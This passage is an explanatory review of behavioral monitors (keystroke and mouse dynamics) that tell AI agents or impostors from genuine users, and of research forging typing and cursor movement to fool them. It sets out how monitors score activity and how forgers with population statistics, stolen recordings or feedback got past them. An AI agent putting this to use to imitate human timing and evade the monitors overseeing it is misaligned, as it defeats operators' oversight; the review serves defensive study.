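# How well behavioral monitors of AI agents hold up against imitation of normal activity

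## How does a behavioral monitor tell one source of activity from another?

A behavioral monitor classifies a source of activity by how it acts rather than by the identity it presents, such as a password or an account name. It can use typing rhythm, the path of a mouse cursor, and the order and timing of requests as evidence of who or what is acting. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to nineteenth-century psychological experiments, which found that a telegraph dispatcher could recognize an operator from the rhythm of the keys. In the 1970s, a researcher at IBM collected keystrokes to identify individuals, and research on mouse movement picked up at the start of this century.

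The same idea is now used to monitor AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, for example in a web browser. An agent can log in with a valid password and use the same browser as anyone else, and then its behavior is one of the few things that might reveal it. But anyone who can record normal behavior can try to imitate it. A monitor may separate sources very well until somebody tries to blend in, and then do much worse. How much worse depends on what the monitor measures and how it turns the measurements into a decision.

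### Three tasks

One task is to tell an agent from a person on a website. The site receives clicks, cursor positions and key presses, and its operator wants to know whether a person produced them, regardless of which person. *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (Li, Devlen and Hou, 2026) describes two earlier bot detectors that draw the cursor's path as an image and use color to represent timing.

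A monitor can also check whether an account is acting as it usually does. Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), in *Keystroke Dynamics*, give the example of an online examination system that checks a student's typing both at login and during the test. The same idea applies to AI agents. An agent that files the same reports every morning has habits in the order of its actions and the time between them, and a departure from those habits may mean that someone has stolen its credentials or altered its instructions.

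Companies that sell access to AI models must instead distinguish abusive traffic from ordinary traffic. They usually have no keyboard or mouse activity to observe, only the times, sizes, order and content of the requests. From these, a company may have to notice, for example, that forty accounts with no apparent connection are working together on one job.

The basis for comparison depends on the task. For the account, the monitor compares new activity with that account's past activity. For the website, it compares a visitor with people in general, and perhaps with known agents as well. For the AI service, it compares a customer with ordinary customers and with abuse the company has already caught. In each case the monitor measures resemblance, which is only a proxy for what the operator cares about. For example, an account owner with a sprained wrist will type strangely, and an abusive customer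 may send requests at an ordinary pace.

Behavioral monitors all work in much the same way. They turn events into features and features into a profile, then score new activity and compare the score with a threshold. Keystrokes are the easiest example to follow.

### From events to features

For each keystroke, a keyboard provides only the key's code and the times it was pressed and released. A web page can record those times without special permission, as Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) point out in *TypeNet*, and this is much of the method's commercial appeal.

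Hold time is the time between pressing and releasing one key. Inter-key time is the time between pressing one key and pressing the next. Suppose a typist presses S at 0 milliseconds (ms), releases it at 100 ms and presses E at 200 ms. The hold time of S is 100 ms and the inter-key time is 200 ms. The gap between releasing S and pressing E is the inter-key time minus the hold time, or 100 ms. Fast typists often press the next key before releasing the last one. If the typist presses E at 80 ms, while S is still down, the gap is −20 ms. A negative gap means that the two key presses overlap. How often a person overlaps keys, and on which pairs of letters, is part of that person's typing style.

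An eight-character password gives eight hold times and seven inter-key times, or fifteen features. Tey, Gupta and Gao used this layout in *I can be You*. They also noted that the computer's clock limits the precision of the measurements. Code in a web page reports times in milliseconds, but the Windows XP machines of the day updated their clocks roughly every 16 ms, so the recorded timings came in steps of about that size. When a typist's hold times vary by only about 10 ms, the clock adds as much variation as the typing itself.

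Mouse data consist of cursor positions, each with a time and a label such as "move" or "press". From two consecutive positions, a program can compute speed, which is the distance √(Δx² + Δy²) divided by the elapsed time Δt. It can also compute horizontal and vertical velocity separately, which preserves direction. From a longer sequence, it can compute acceleration, the length of pauses, and curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. Researchers have never settled on a list of features, and the studies that Li and Hou's team surveyed used anywhere from 13 to 144 hand-designed ones.

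Mouse movement also has a regularity that typing lacks, because the hand is usually aiming at something. Fitts's law, a finding from experimental psychology, relates the time a movement takes to its difficulty, log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. A button 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits; doubling its width reduces the difficulty to 3 bits. According to Khan and colleagues, the researcher Zheng confirmed the relation for people clicking text links on a web forum, but did not use it as a feature for recognizing anyone. A monitor can use the law to check whether a movement's speed fits its target, in addition to checking the movement's path.

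Recent systems leave much of the choice of features to a neural network. Li and colleagues split the mouse record into windows of 125 movement events. In their best-performing design, they fill a 125-by-125 grid with the distance between every pair of cursor positions in the window, add speed or velocity, and feed the grid as an image to a network that other researchers had already trained on pictures. The designer no longer has to decide that a feature such as curvature matters, but it is harder to tell afterwards what the monitor is responding to.

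### Profile, score and threshold

To enroll a user, a simple monitor collects several samples and records two numbers for each feature: the mean, and the average distance of the samples from that mean, which serves as the deviation. Those pairs of numbers are the profile. The scaled Manhattan score of a new sample is then

score = sum over features of |x − mean| / deviation

where x is the new sample's value for the feature. A score of zero means that the sample sits exactly on the user's average. Higher scores mean less resemblance.

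A simple profile might have only two features: hold time, with a mean of 100 ms and a deviation of 10 ms, and inter-key time, with a mean of 200 ms and a deviation of 40 ms. A sample with a hold time of 110 ms and an inter-key time of 240 ms scores 10/10 + 40/40 = 2. A sample with a hold time of 130 ms and an inter-key time of 160 ms scores 30/10 + 40/40 = 4. If the threshold is 3, the monitor accepts the first sample and rejects the second. Both are 40 ms from the mean inter-key time, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from hold time.

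Dividing by the deviation makes the score reflect a person's habits, not just a difference in milliseconds. A third sample might have the usual hold time of 100 ms but an inter-key time of 280 ms, which is 80 ms from the mean. That is farther from the means than either of the other samples, but it scores only 80/40 = 2 because this user's inter-key times vary widely. Plain Euclidean distance from the means ignores the deviations, so it would give this sample 80 and the rejected sample 50, wrongly ranking this one as more unusual.

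The score has two weaknesses that matter for imitation. First, it adds up the features one at a time, so it ignores how they vary together. Results for the detector's original design, by Araújo and colleagues, support this. Using only hold and inter-key times, it wrongly accepted 5.59% of impostors and wrongly rejected 1.27% of genuine attempts. When Araújo's team added the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, wrongful acceptances fell to 1.89%, while wrongful rejections rose only slightly, to 1.45%. The gap is just the difference between two times the monitor already had, but including it lets the score reflect how those times relate. In the example above, the usual gap is 100 ms; the accepted sample has a gap of 130 ms, and the rejected one a gap of 30 ms, which is much further off. Second, the score penalizes only distance from the mean, so it cannot flag a series of samples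 for being too regular.

Neural systems follow the same outline but replace the means and deviations with the output of a network. In TypeNet, each keystroke enters the network as four timings and a key code, and the network condenses a whole sequence into a list of 128 numbers. Training uses three sequences at a time, two from one person and one from someone else, and adjusts the network until the lists for the two from the same person are closer to each other than either is to the third. To enroll a user, the system stores the lists for a few of their sequences. It then scores a new sequence by its average distance from the stored lists and compares that score with a threshold to make a decision. Acien and colleagues trained the desktop version on 68,000 people and tested it on others. A real service would also have to use the network on people outside the training data, because retraining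 it for every new customer would be impractical.

### Two kinds of error

A monitor can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor samples that it accepts as genuine, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine samples that it rejects. In the website task, the impostor samples come from agents and the genuine samples come from people.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that five genuine samples score 1.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4, and five impostor samples score 2.4, 3.7, 4.0, 5.1 and 6.3. With the threshold at 3, the monitor rejects one genuine sample and accepts one impostor, so both rates are 20%. Lower the threshold to 2.2 and no impostor gets in, but two genuine samples out of five now fail. Raise it to 3.9 and every genuine sample passes, along with two of the impostors. No setting gets all ten right, because the two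 groups overlap. (Some systems score similarity instead of distance, in which case a higher threshold is the stricter one.)

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection are equal, here 20%. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system's performance in one number that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. But operators seldom want to run at that threshold, and at other thresholds one of the two error rates can be much higher. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the Keystroke Verification Challenge, an open competition whose winning system has an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones. The table gives the share of genuine samples that the same system rejects when the operator fixes the false acceptance rate in advance.

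| False acceptance rate | Genuine samples rejected, desktop | Genuine samples rejected, phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| 1% | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| 0.1% | 44.17% | 63.62% |

To let through only one impostor in a thousand, an operator must reject nearly half of the genuine desktop samples. The competition's second-place system had an equal error rate of about 4%, but if set to reject only one genuine sample in a thousand, it would let through more than half of the impostors.

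When a monitor checks an account continuously, its errors accumulate. Shadman and colleagues describe two measures of this: the average number of actions an impostor completes before the monitor locks the account, and the average number a genuine user completes before the monitor locks it by mistake. At the 1% setting in the table, the desktop system rejects about one genuine sentence in eight. If it locked the account at the first rejection, and rejections fell at random, the owner would last about eight sentences. Working systems therefore have to combine evidence from many samples before they act, which gives an impostor more time. Even then, where impostors are rare, genuine users will trigger most of the alarms.

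### Accuracy when nobody is imitating

Nearly all published accuracy figures come from zero-effort tests, in which the impostors don't try to resemble the target. Researchers usually record many people typing, then treat one person's samples as impostor attempts against another person's profile.

The early work dealt with passwords, where everyone types the same characters. Teams had tested different detectors on different people, so nobody could say which was best until Killourhy and Maxion of Carnegie Mellon University compared 14 detectors in 2009. The university's public database from that year holds samples from 51 typists. The scaled Manhattan detector ranked first, ahead of more elaborate methods. Because of that ranking, Tey and colleagues later chose it as the detector their volunteers would try to fool by imitation.

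Free typing is harder because the monitor has to compare different texts, such as two different emails. Older methods compensated by using long samples. One line of work that Acien's team reviewed needed 10,000 keystrokes for the profile and another 1,000 for each decision, and typing those 1,000 took about six minutes. TypeNet uses sequences of 50 keystrokes, about a sentence, which take ten seconds to type at the average speed in its test data of about five keys a second. With five sequences for the profile and one for the decision, its equal error rate in a test with 1,000 people was 2.2% on desktop keyboards and 9.2% on touchscreens.

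Longer typing samples reduce error only up to a point. With one enrollment sequence on a desktop, the error fell from 8.6% at 30 keystrokes to 4.5% at 70, but only to 4.1% at 150. Adding enrollment sequences helped more, presumably because seeing a person type on several occasions shows how much their typing varies. With ten sequences of 70 keystrokes, the error fell to 1.2%.

The Keystroke Verification Challenge tested competing systems under the same procedure, using 15,000 people on desktops and 5,000 on phones, none of whom had contributed to the training data. For each decision, a system compared one sentence, typically about 50 characters long, with five enrollment sentences. The winning system was *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024). For every keystroke, its network also receives the hold time and inter-key time expected from an average typist on the same keys.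 The network can then use how a person's timing differs from the average, as well as how long each key takes.

With one threshold for everybody, this system's equal error rates are the 3.33% and 3.61% already given. With a separate threshold for each person, they fall to 0.77% on desktop and 1.03% on phones. These lower figures are partly an artifact of the evaluation, which picks each person's best threshold after the fact from that person's own ten genuine and twenty impostor scores. A working monitor would have no impostor scores for a new user. TypeNet shows the same effect. Its 2.2% is an average over personal thresholds, and the challenge's organizers measured 6.76% when they ran the desktop model with a shared threshold. The higher figures are the better guide for a service that has to set one threshold for all its users.

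The way the data were collected is a more serious reason for caution. Both TypeNet and the challenge rely on two very large collections from Aalto University in Finland, where volunteers copied out short English sentences on a website. Each typed fifteen sentences in a row on one device. The tests therefore mostly measure whether a monitor can tell that two sentences come from the same person in the same sitting at the same keyboard, not whether it would recognize that person next month on a new laptop. When Acien and colleagues tried their desktop model on Clarkson II, a record of 103 people's ordinary typing over two and a half years, the equal error rate rose from 2.2% to 26.8%. González and colleagues reached 9.10% on the same collection, but only after further training on it and with ten enrollment samples instead of five. That is still about twelve times the 0.77% their system achieved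 on the copied sentences, and the figure is imprecise because they held back only ten people for the test. These results suggest that the error rate for everyday typing is nearer 10% than 1%.

Results for mouse movement vary even more. The 2014 study *Performance evaluation of anomaly-detection algorithms for mouse dynamics* compared 17 detectors on 17,400 samples from 58 people, roughly as Killourhy and Maxion had done for the keyboard. The best six had equal error rates between 8.81% and 11.63%, using 6.1 seconds of data for each decision. Twelve years later, the image-based method of Li and colleagues has error rates of 4.94%, 6.16% and 0.59% on three public datasets, and 5.21% and 12.70% on the two test sets of a fourth, Balabit. Its highest error rate is thus about twenty times its lowest, so a single accuracy figure for "mouse biometrics" would be of little use.

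A single window of 125 events was too little for a practical decision, so Li's group combines the scores of several windows. How long a window lasts depends on the hardware. *BEACON* (2026), a dataset of computer-game play, records the cursor more than 500 times a second, so 125 events can pass in a quarter of a second of steady movement. With ten seconds of this data, models could identify the right player more than half the time. This task differs from checking a claimed identity because the model has to choose among all the players. Skilled players of shooting games may also move the cursor in unusually distinctive ways.

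Li's team also found that their models generally did better when the images showed where on the screen the cursor had been as well as the shape of its path. Position can reflect a person's habits, but it also depends on the size of the screen and the layout of whatever program is open. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognizing a person's desk and work rather than how they move the cursor. An employer checking an account may welcome this extra evidence, but a stranger who sits down at the same desk would reproduce much of it without trying.

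Type2Branch acknowledges that its evaluation assumes zero-effort impostors, who do not try to imitate the target, and that a more advanced attack could reveal worse performance. Its designers knew of no public database of trained impostors that they could use to test this. The challenge made half of its comparisons slightly harder by choosing impostors of the same age group and sex as the target, but these were still zero-effort impostors.

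### What an attacker may know

How hard an impostor can try depends on what the impostor knows, and it helps to distinguish four levels.

At the lowest level, called the zero-effort test, the attacker knows nothing about normal behavior or doesn't use what they know. For the website task, the equivalent is an AI agent run unmodified, with no attempt to look human.

An attacker with population statistics knows typical hold times, the spread of inter-key times for common letter pairs, and typical cursor speeds, but doesn't need to know anything about the particular target. These statistics are easy to get because the large datasets that researchers use to build monitors are public. González and colleagues cite studies in which attacks from statistical models had significant success, and take them as a sign that zero-effort results are too optimistic.

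Data on the specific target is a stronger resource for the attacker, who may have recordings of the victim's typing or the stored profile from a leaked database. Tey and colleagues are right to treat these as separate cases, because the scaled Manhattan score depends on both the means and the deviations of the victim's timings. A leaked profile contains both exactly, while a handful of recordings gives a fair estimate of the means but a poorer one of the deviations.

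At the highest level, the attacker gets feedback from the detector. They learn either whether the monitor accepted an attempt or the full score it received, and can adjust the next attempt. This level overlaps with the one below, because an attacker who has the leaked profile and knows the scoring rule can calculate the score without using the real system, which leaves the operator no failed attempts to notice.

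Population statistics help an attacker more against some monitors than others. A monitor that guards one person's account compares activity with that person's own, so an attacker who imitates a typical person still looks like a stranger, which the monitor is designed to reject. A monitor that separates agents from people accepts any activity sufficiently like a person's, so population statistics already describe what the attacker needs to imitate. Nearly all the accuracy figures above are for recognizing individuals, which makes them a doubtful guide to how well a website can detect an agent that imitates people in general.

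## What happened when researchers forged typing?

Before about 2010, hardly anyone had checked whether an attacker could forge typing. *A Survey of Biometric keystroke Dynamics* (2009) found very little research on the security of keystroke dynamics and no reports of anybody breaking a real system. It called guessing a typing rhythm impossible, but warned that spyware could record a user's timings and let an attacker reproduce them. In a 2007 master's thesis described by Tey and colleagues, Rundhaug gave 21 people feedback while they practised typing like someone else. The difference between their typing and the target's shrank by only 9.7%, and Rundhaug thought typing rhythm combined with a password might be very secure.

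Later experiments produced false acceptance rates from under 2% to 99%. Differences in what the attacker knew explain much of that range, but not all of it.

### Attackers who knew how other people type

Stefan, Shu and Yao (2012), in *Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries*, ran one of the early tests of synthetic forgery, in which a program generates input events to resemble a person's. They recorded 20 people typing five short strings, 35 times each. Their monitor computed more than a hundred timings from a 14-character web address. For each person and string, it used a separate support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of samples. When human impostors typed without trying to imitate anyone, the monitor accepted 2.3% to 4.5% of their samples, depending on the string.

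The forgery test used ten of the people, three of the strings and two simple statistical bots. Each bot had data on how the other 19 people typed the string but none on the owner, because the researchers ruled out attackers who could record the owner. The monitor accepted an average of 1.5% of the forged samples, or about 31 out of 2,100, with rates from 0% to 3.4% depending on the bot and the string. On the same three strings, people who weren't trying to imitate the owner had passed 3.4% of the time.

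The design of the study suggests two reasons why imitation did worse than no imitation at all. First, the bots always released one key before pressing the next. Many of the human typists overlapped their keystrokes, and Stefan's team found that this overlap was among the features that best separated people from bots. Second, the researchers trained each classifier on samples from the owner and the bot, then tested it on further samples from the same bot. The 1.5% therefore measures how well a monitor catches a forger after training on that forger's output. The researchers also tuned each classifier's settings by hand to get the best results, which probably makes the monitors look slightly better than they are.

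Serwadda and Phoha (2013), in *Examining a large keystroke biometrics dataset for statistical-attack openings*, gave their attacker the same kind of knowledge on a much larger scale. They used statistics on the typing of more than 3,000 people, collected over two years, to forge a typical user's typing and attack three password monitors with it. The attack raised the monitors' mean equal error rates by 28.6% to 84.4% compared with a zero-effort test.

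These are relative increases. If a monitor starts with an equal error rate of 10%, a 28.6% rise takes it to 12.9% and an 84.4% rise takes it to 18.4%. Those increases are serious, but most forgeries still fail. However, an equal error rate under attack assumes that the operator has reset the threshold to suit the attack. If the threshold stays the same, only false acceptances rise, and they rise by more than the equal error rate does.

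The attack did more harm when the monitor's profile came from a shorter string. This is probably because a forgery of the typical user matches any particular target on some keys and misses on others, and a short string has fewer keys on which it can miss. As a rough example, suppose that a monitor averages the scaled distance over all the features, that genuine samples average 1.0 and forgeries 1.5, and that the distance on any one feature has a standard deviation of 1. The average over n independent features then has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Strings of four, eight and 16 characters have 7, 15 and 31 hold and inter-key times, so with the threshold halfway between the two averages, the error rates would be about 25%, 17% and 8%. Real timings are not independent, so longer strings help less than this in practice.

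Serwadda and Phoha also found that forged typing affected some users considerably more than others. Sae-Bae and Memon (2022) describe a possible reason in *Distinguishability of keystroke dynamic template*. When a monitor scales its score by each user's own deviation, people whose typing varies a lot have higher false acceptance rates.

An attacker can also imitate people whose typing easily passes for that of others. Sun and Upadhyaya (2018), in *Synthetic forgery attack against continuous keystroke authentication systems*, searched a large dataset for such people and based their forgeries on them. They reported initial results in which existing monitors became worse at recognizing users.

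### Attackers with recordings of the target

Monitors did much worse when the attacker had some of the target's own typing. *Making Impostor Pass Rates Meaningless* (Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, 2011) tested continuous verification, in which a monitor keeps checking whatever the user types. Its 50 participants each typed roughly 1,300 to 2,900 keystrokes of free text over three periods. Two verifiers had equal error rates of 10% to 15% against zero-effort impostors, who don't try to imitate the target. The researchers then gave the attacker timings from 50 to 200 of the target's keystrokes, less than two lines of a typical email, and made 10,000 forged attempts on each user. At worst, 87.75% of the forgeries passed, at verifier settings that let through fewer than 11% of zero-effort impostors.

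The 87.75% is the highest success rate they found, not the average. The same researchers tested forgery more broadly in *Snoop-Forge-Replay Attacks on Continuous Verification With Keystrokes* (2013), running 2,640 experiments with four verification methods, three types of keystroke timing and eleven settings for how the monitor matches pairs of keys. The attack worked against all of them, even when the attacker had only 20 to 100 stolen keystrokes. Rahman (2013) explains in a doctoral dissertation on both sets of experiments that only the earlier forgeries targeted a specific verifier. An operator therefore gains little by keeping the choice of verifier secret.

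Neural verifiers have had less testing of this kind. Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola (2022), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack*, trained a neural network on one volunteer's typing from the Aalto collection and used it to forge more. Their verifier, a version of TypeNet, matched the forgeries to the volunteer's real typing about 95% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether the words were in their original order or a random one.

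The test was very small, with one target, 20 forged sequences of 15 characters in each condition, and a verifier trained on 25 people. Acien and colleagues had trained theirs on 68,000 people and given it 50 keystrokes at a time. The researchers also left out an obvious comparison, how often the verifier matches two real sequences from the volunteer. The verifier did not simply match everything, since it told the forgeries from other people's typing with at least 95% accuracy, but those other people were the ones in its training data. The result shows that forgery can work against a neural verifier, but the 95% is not a good estimate of how often it would work against a full-scale one.

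### People who practised with feedback

The forgeries described so far all came from programs. Tey and colleagues tested whether a person could learn to type like somebody else. They had 84 volunteers type an assigned eight-character password 200 times in their own way. 37 of them had an easy password, and the other 47 had a harder one with a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark. A week later, each volunteer was given one of ten targets to imitate and practised for at least 30 minutes, with feedback on how close each attempt came. The monitor they had to fool used the scaled Manhattan score.

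Even before the training, this monitor accepted 24% of attempts on the easy password and 20% on the hard one. One of the 84 volunteers passed more than 80% of the time without any information about the target. One case is not enough to estimate how common such natural matches are, but an organization with many accounts and many would-be intruders should expect some.

During training, the volunteers knew the target's mean timings but not the deviations. A thief with only a few recordings would be in much the same position. When the researchers simulated estimating a profile from ten samples, the estimated mean was within 10% of the true one 74% of the time, but the estimated deviation was close to the true one only 21% of the time. Without knowing the deviations, the volunteers reached false acceptance rates of 63% on the easy password and 42% on the hard one.

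Those two figures come from each person's best 20 consecutive tries, whereas the 24% and 20% are averages over all tries. The researchers used the best run because people experiment while they learn and get bored later, so an average over the whole session understates what they can do by the end. But the best run also partly reflects luck. An impostor with a 24% chance of passing on each try would typically have a run of 20 with about nine passes, or 45%, somewhere in 200 tries. Over all tries, acceptance rose from 24% before training to 47% after it on the easy password, and from 20% to 29% on the hard one, though the second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Practice with partial information clearly helped on the easy password, but the evidence that it helped on the hard one depends on counting only the best runs.

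The volunteers' results also varied widely. In their best runs, 56 did better than the untrained average, 12 did the same and 16 did worse. The volunteers were working from an approximate score, because the monitor's real score can't be calculated without the deviations. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.54, and a volunteer could improve on one while getting worse on the other. Men reached 63% in their best runs and women 42%. Typing speed relative to the target and consistency beforehand made no difference, and starting out similar to the target helped only a little.

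For the last stage, the researchers picked 14 volunteers who had shown both interest and ability. They gave them the target's complete profile, feedback based on the monitor's exact score, cash bonuses for improvement and up to two hours to practise. In the volunteers' best runs, the monitor accepted 99% of their attempts. This, too, probably overstates how often the next attempt would succeed, because someone who passes 90% of the time will almost certainly have a perfect run of 20 somewhere in 300 tries. Even so, a monitor that accepts an impostor 90% of the time is not much use.

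Tightening the threshold would not have made the monitor reliable. For one target, the original threshold gave an equal error rate of 20%, but two of the trained attackers could pass it every time. To equalize the two kinds of error again, the operator would have had to tighten the threshold until the monitor rejected 70% of the target's own attempts, and it would still have accepted 70% of the attackers'.

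### Forging a person in general

The monitors in all these studies protect one person's account. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) instead studies how to tell people from machines, in order to detect USB devices that pose as keyboards and type malicious commands. Its monitor keeps no profile of the user and does not see which keys are pressed. It sees only how long each key is held and the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next.

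The human typing came from 18,816 sessions in a public collection. *Dataset of Human-written and Synthesized Samples of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (González, 2022) had paired human sentences with forgeries of the same text, made with varying knowledge of the typist. Lotto's team used some of these forgeries and added others, made with methods ranging from simple random timing to neural networks. Each forgery reproduced the keys of a human session exactly, so only the timing could reveal it.

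Lotto's team reports results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human session. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. When the team trained and tested a monitor on the same type of forgery, it was nearly perfect. When they tested it on other types, the AUC often fell, sometimes badly. The broadest training set mixed four types of forgery. The monitor trained on it, tested on 70 keystrokes at a time, scored above 0.9 on every type except three, where it scored 0.887, 0.714 and 0.712.

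A monitor with an AUC of 0.9 still makes many errors. If the scores of people and forgeries follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an equal error rate of about 18%, and an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to about 35%. At the higher rate, a website would turn away about a third of its human visitors, which is too many for it to keep using the monitor.

More sophisticated forgeries were not reliably harder to catch, and the two with the lowest detection scores were fairly simple. Monitors trained only on certain statistical forgeries scored above 0.9 against the neural networks' output, but training on that output did not reliably help against simpler forgeries. Training on something similar in structure to the test forgery mattered more than training on sophisticated forgeries. Accuracy rose quickly as samples grew from 10 to 70 keystrokes, then mostly leveled off between 70 and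 100.

These results have not yet been tested under real conditions. Lotto and colleagues did not send the forged sessions through a physical device, which would change the timings somewhat, and nobody has measured in which direction. They also divided the data by session rather than by person, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. A monitor might do worse with people who were not in its training data.

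In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026), who works for a company in the field, trained five classifiers only on human typing and crude automation. Condrey reports that the classifiers separated the two perfectly, but that at least 99.8% of forged sessions passed them. Together with the results of Lotto's team, this suggests that a monitor's perfect score against crude bots is almost useless for predicting how it will handle a forger who uses human timings.

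### Does the attacker's knowledge explain the results?

The table covers the monitors that protect one person's account, ordered by what the attacker knew. Unless otherwise noted, each figure is the share of impostor samples the monitor accepted.

| Study | What the attacker knew | Without forgery | With forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan and colleagues | How 19 other people typed the string | 3.4% | 1.5% |
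| Serwadda and Phoha | Statistics from more than 3,000 people | Zero-effort equal error rate | Equal error rate 28.6% to 84.4% higher |
| Rahman and colleagues | 50 to 200 of the target's keystrokes | Under 11% | Up to 87.75% |
| Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues | The target's typing of copied sentences | Not measured | About 95% |
| Tey and colleagues, easy password | The target's mean timings, with feedback | 24% | 47% of all tries, 63% in best runs |
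| Tey and colleagues, hard password | The target's mean timings, with feedback | 20% | 29% of all tries, 42% in best runs |
| Tey and colleagues, 14 selected people | The target's full profile, with exact feedback | 84% with mean timings only (best runs) | 99% (best runs) |

Stefan's result differs from the others. This may be partly because the bots knew too little, had long strings to reproduce and faced a monitor with many features. There is some evidence for each explanation, but together they do not fully account for the 1.5%.

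Having data on the target clearly helps attackers in general, since those with the highest acceptance rates all had it. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Tey's 14 selected volunteers, whose acceptance rate rose from 84% to 99% on the same day when they received the full profile. But the researchers also added bonuses and practice time at that point, so the profile may not explain the whole increase.

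Differences in what the attackers knew do not explain why Stefan's bots did so much worse than Serwadda and Phoha's. Neither attacker had any data on the target. Stefan had data on 19 other people and Serwadda and Phoha on more than 3,000, but the larger sample improves an attacker's guess at the target's average timing only slightly. Suppose that people's average timings on some key are spread around the population mean with a standard deviation of s. An attacker who knows the population mean exactly will typically miss a target's average by s. Estimating the mean from 19 people adds an error of s/√19, or 0.23s, and the two errors combine to √(1 + 1/19) × s, or about 1.03s. The smaller sample therefore makes the typical error only about 3% larger. A bigger sample can reveal more than averages, but better averages alone would not turn a failed attack into a successful one.

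Sample length is a somewhat better explanation. The strings in Stefan's forgery test had 9, 14 and 21 characters, and both bots did best on the shortest. That fits Serwadda and Phoha's finding, although the shortest string was also a less familiar one, and people type unfamiliar strings less consistently. Length offers much less protection against an attacker who has recorded the target. Rahman and colleagues forged free text, which gives a monitor far more typing to examine than a password does, and still got most of their forgeries through in the worst case. The arithmetic above suggests why. A longer sample makes it easier to detect a difference between the forger's averages and the target's, but if the forger has copied the target's averages, there is little difference to detect.

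It is harder to say whether more features would have helped the other monitors. Stefan's monitor computed over a hundred timings for a 14-character string, but 14 keys produce only 28 press and release times, and so at most 27 independent intervals. The rest are combinations of these. Combinations can still be useful, as the gap between keys was for Araújo's monitor. Tey's team left the gap out because they worried it would confuse their volunteers, so the monitor they defeated was weaker than it could have been. They suggested that giving the gap extra weight might be a simple countermeasure if people find it hard to imitate, but they did not test this. The snoop-forge-replay attacks, however, succeeded with all three types of timing that Rahman's team tried. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would keep the forgery fixed and vary only the number of features.

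The training data probably explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Stefan's classifiers were trained on the same bots they were later tested against. Tey's team set their monitor's thresholds with samples from ordinary people, which included no deliberate imitation. Lotto's team kept the human typing, the two timings and the type of classifier the same across experiments, and their monitor was nearly perfect against a forger from its training data but often poor against others.

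Stefan's 1.5% is best compared with those nearly perfect results. It suggests that a monitor can catch a simple forger once the operator has samples of that forger's work. An operator who meets a new forger has no such samples, and the researchers did not test how the same bots would do in that situation. They would have had to train their classifiers only on human impostors and then test them on the bots.

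## What happened when researchers forged mouse movement?

Most of the typing forgeries had to pass as a particular account owner. Forgers of mouse movement often have an easier task, because websites watch the cursor mainly to keep out bots, which are programs that browse automatically, so the forger only has to pass as human. Researchers often discuss imitating a particular person and passing as human together, but the two problems need separate answers.

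### One person or any person

Suppose a monitor measures only average cursor speed, people's averages range from 300 to 1,100 pixels per second, and each person's speed stays within 100 of their own average. If the monitor protects one person's account, it can reject everything outside a band 200 wide. A monitor that admits any human has to accept speeds from 200 to 1,200, a band five times as wide. With three independent features like this one, the acceptable region is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as large. Real features are correlated, which shrinks the ratio, but a forger who only has to pass as some human still has much more room than one who has to pass as a particular person.

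Knowing only how people in general behave helps an attacker less against a monitor that protects one account. In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*, Habib, Khan and colleagues examined attacks that use only population statistics against a particular victim. The attacks succeeded but took several attempts, because people's behavior overlaps in different ways for different biometrics.

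Passing as any human is not always easier than passing as one particular person, though. A website can look for movement that nobody makes, such as a perfectly straight line at constant speed, and it can train its monitor on bots it has already caught. A monitor for one account relies instead on a profile of the owner, which takes time to build and which no website has for a new visitor. Solano, Tengana Hurtado and colleagues (2020), in *A Few-Shot Practical Behavioral Biometrics Model*, note that the most accurate methods need hours of interaction first.

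Instead of forging mouse movement, some attackers pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. A monitor that only checks whether the movement is human should accept it. *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (2023) proposes to catch these "CAPTCHA farms" by checking whether the movement consistently comes from the same person, which requires the monitor to tell one person from another.

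### Passing as the owner of an account

In *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who had broken into the victim's computer and could record mouse movements. The monitor ran on a remote server, and the attacker couldn't see it or its decisions. The attacker's recordings did not overlap with the monitor's training data.

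The researchers attacked two types of monitor. One was a support vector machine (SVM), the kind of classifier Stefan's team had used on typing, and it relied on 64 hand-designed features. The other was a small neural network that worked directly from the cursor's velocity. They tested both on data from 10 people in the Balabit dataset and 23 in TWOS, which was recorded during a competition.

Neither monitor was very accurate even before any movement was forged. The SVM had equal error rates of 23% on Balabit and 24% on TWOS, and the network had 12.5% and 29%. The best published rates were 10% and 13%. The network's 12.5% may be a slip, because it equals one minus its reported AUC of 0.87469. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an equal error rate of about 21%.

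The table gives the percentage of movement sequences that each monitor accepted. The first column of figures is for the owner's own movement, from a separate test in the same paper. The second is for forgeries based on simple statistics of the owner's recordings, and the third is for a neural network's imitation of the owner. For the last two, the attacker built a guessed copy of the monitor and shaped the movement so that the copy would accept it.

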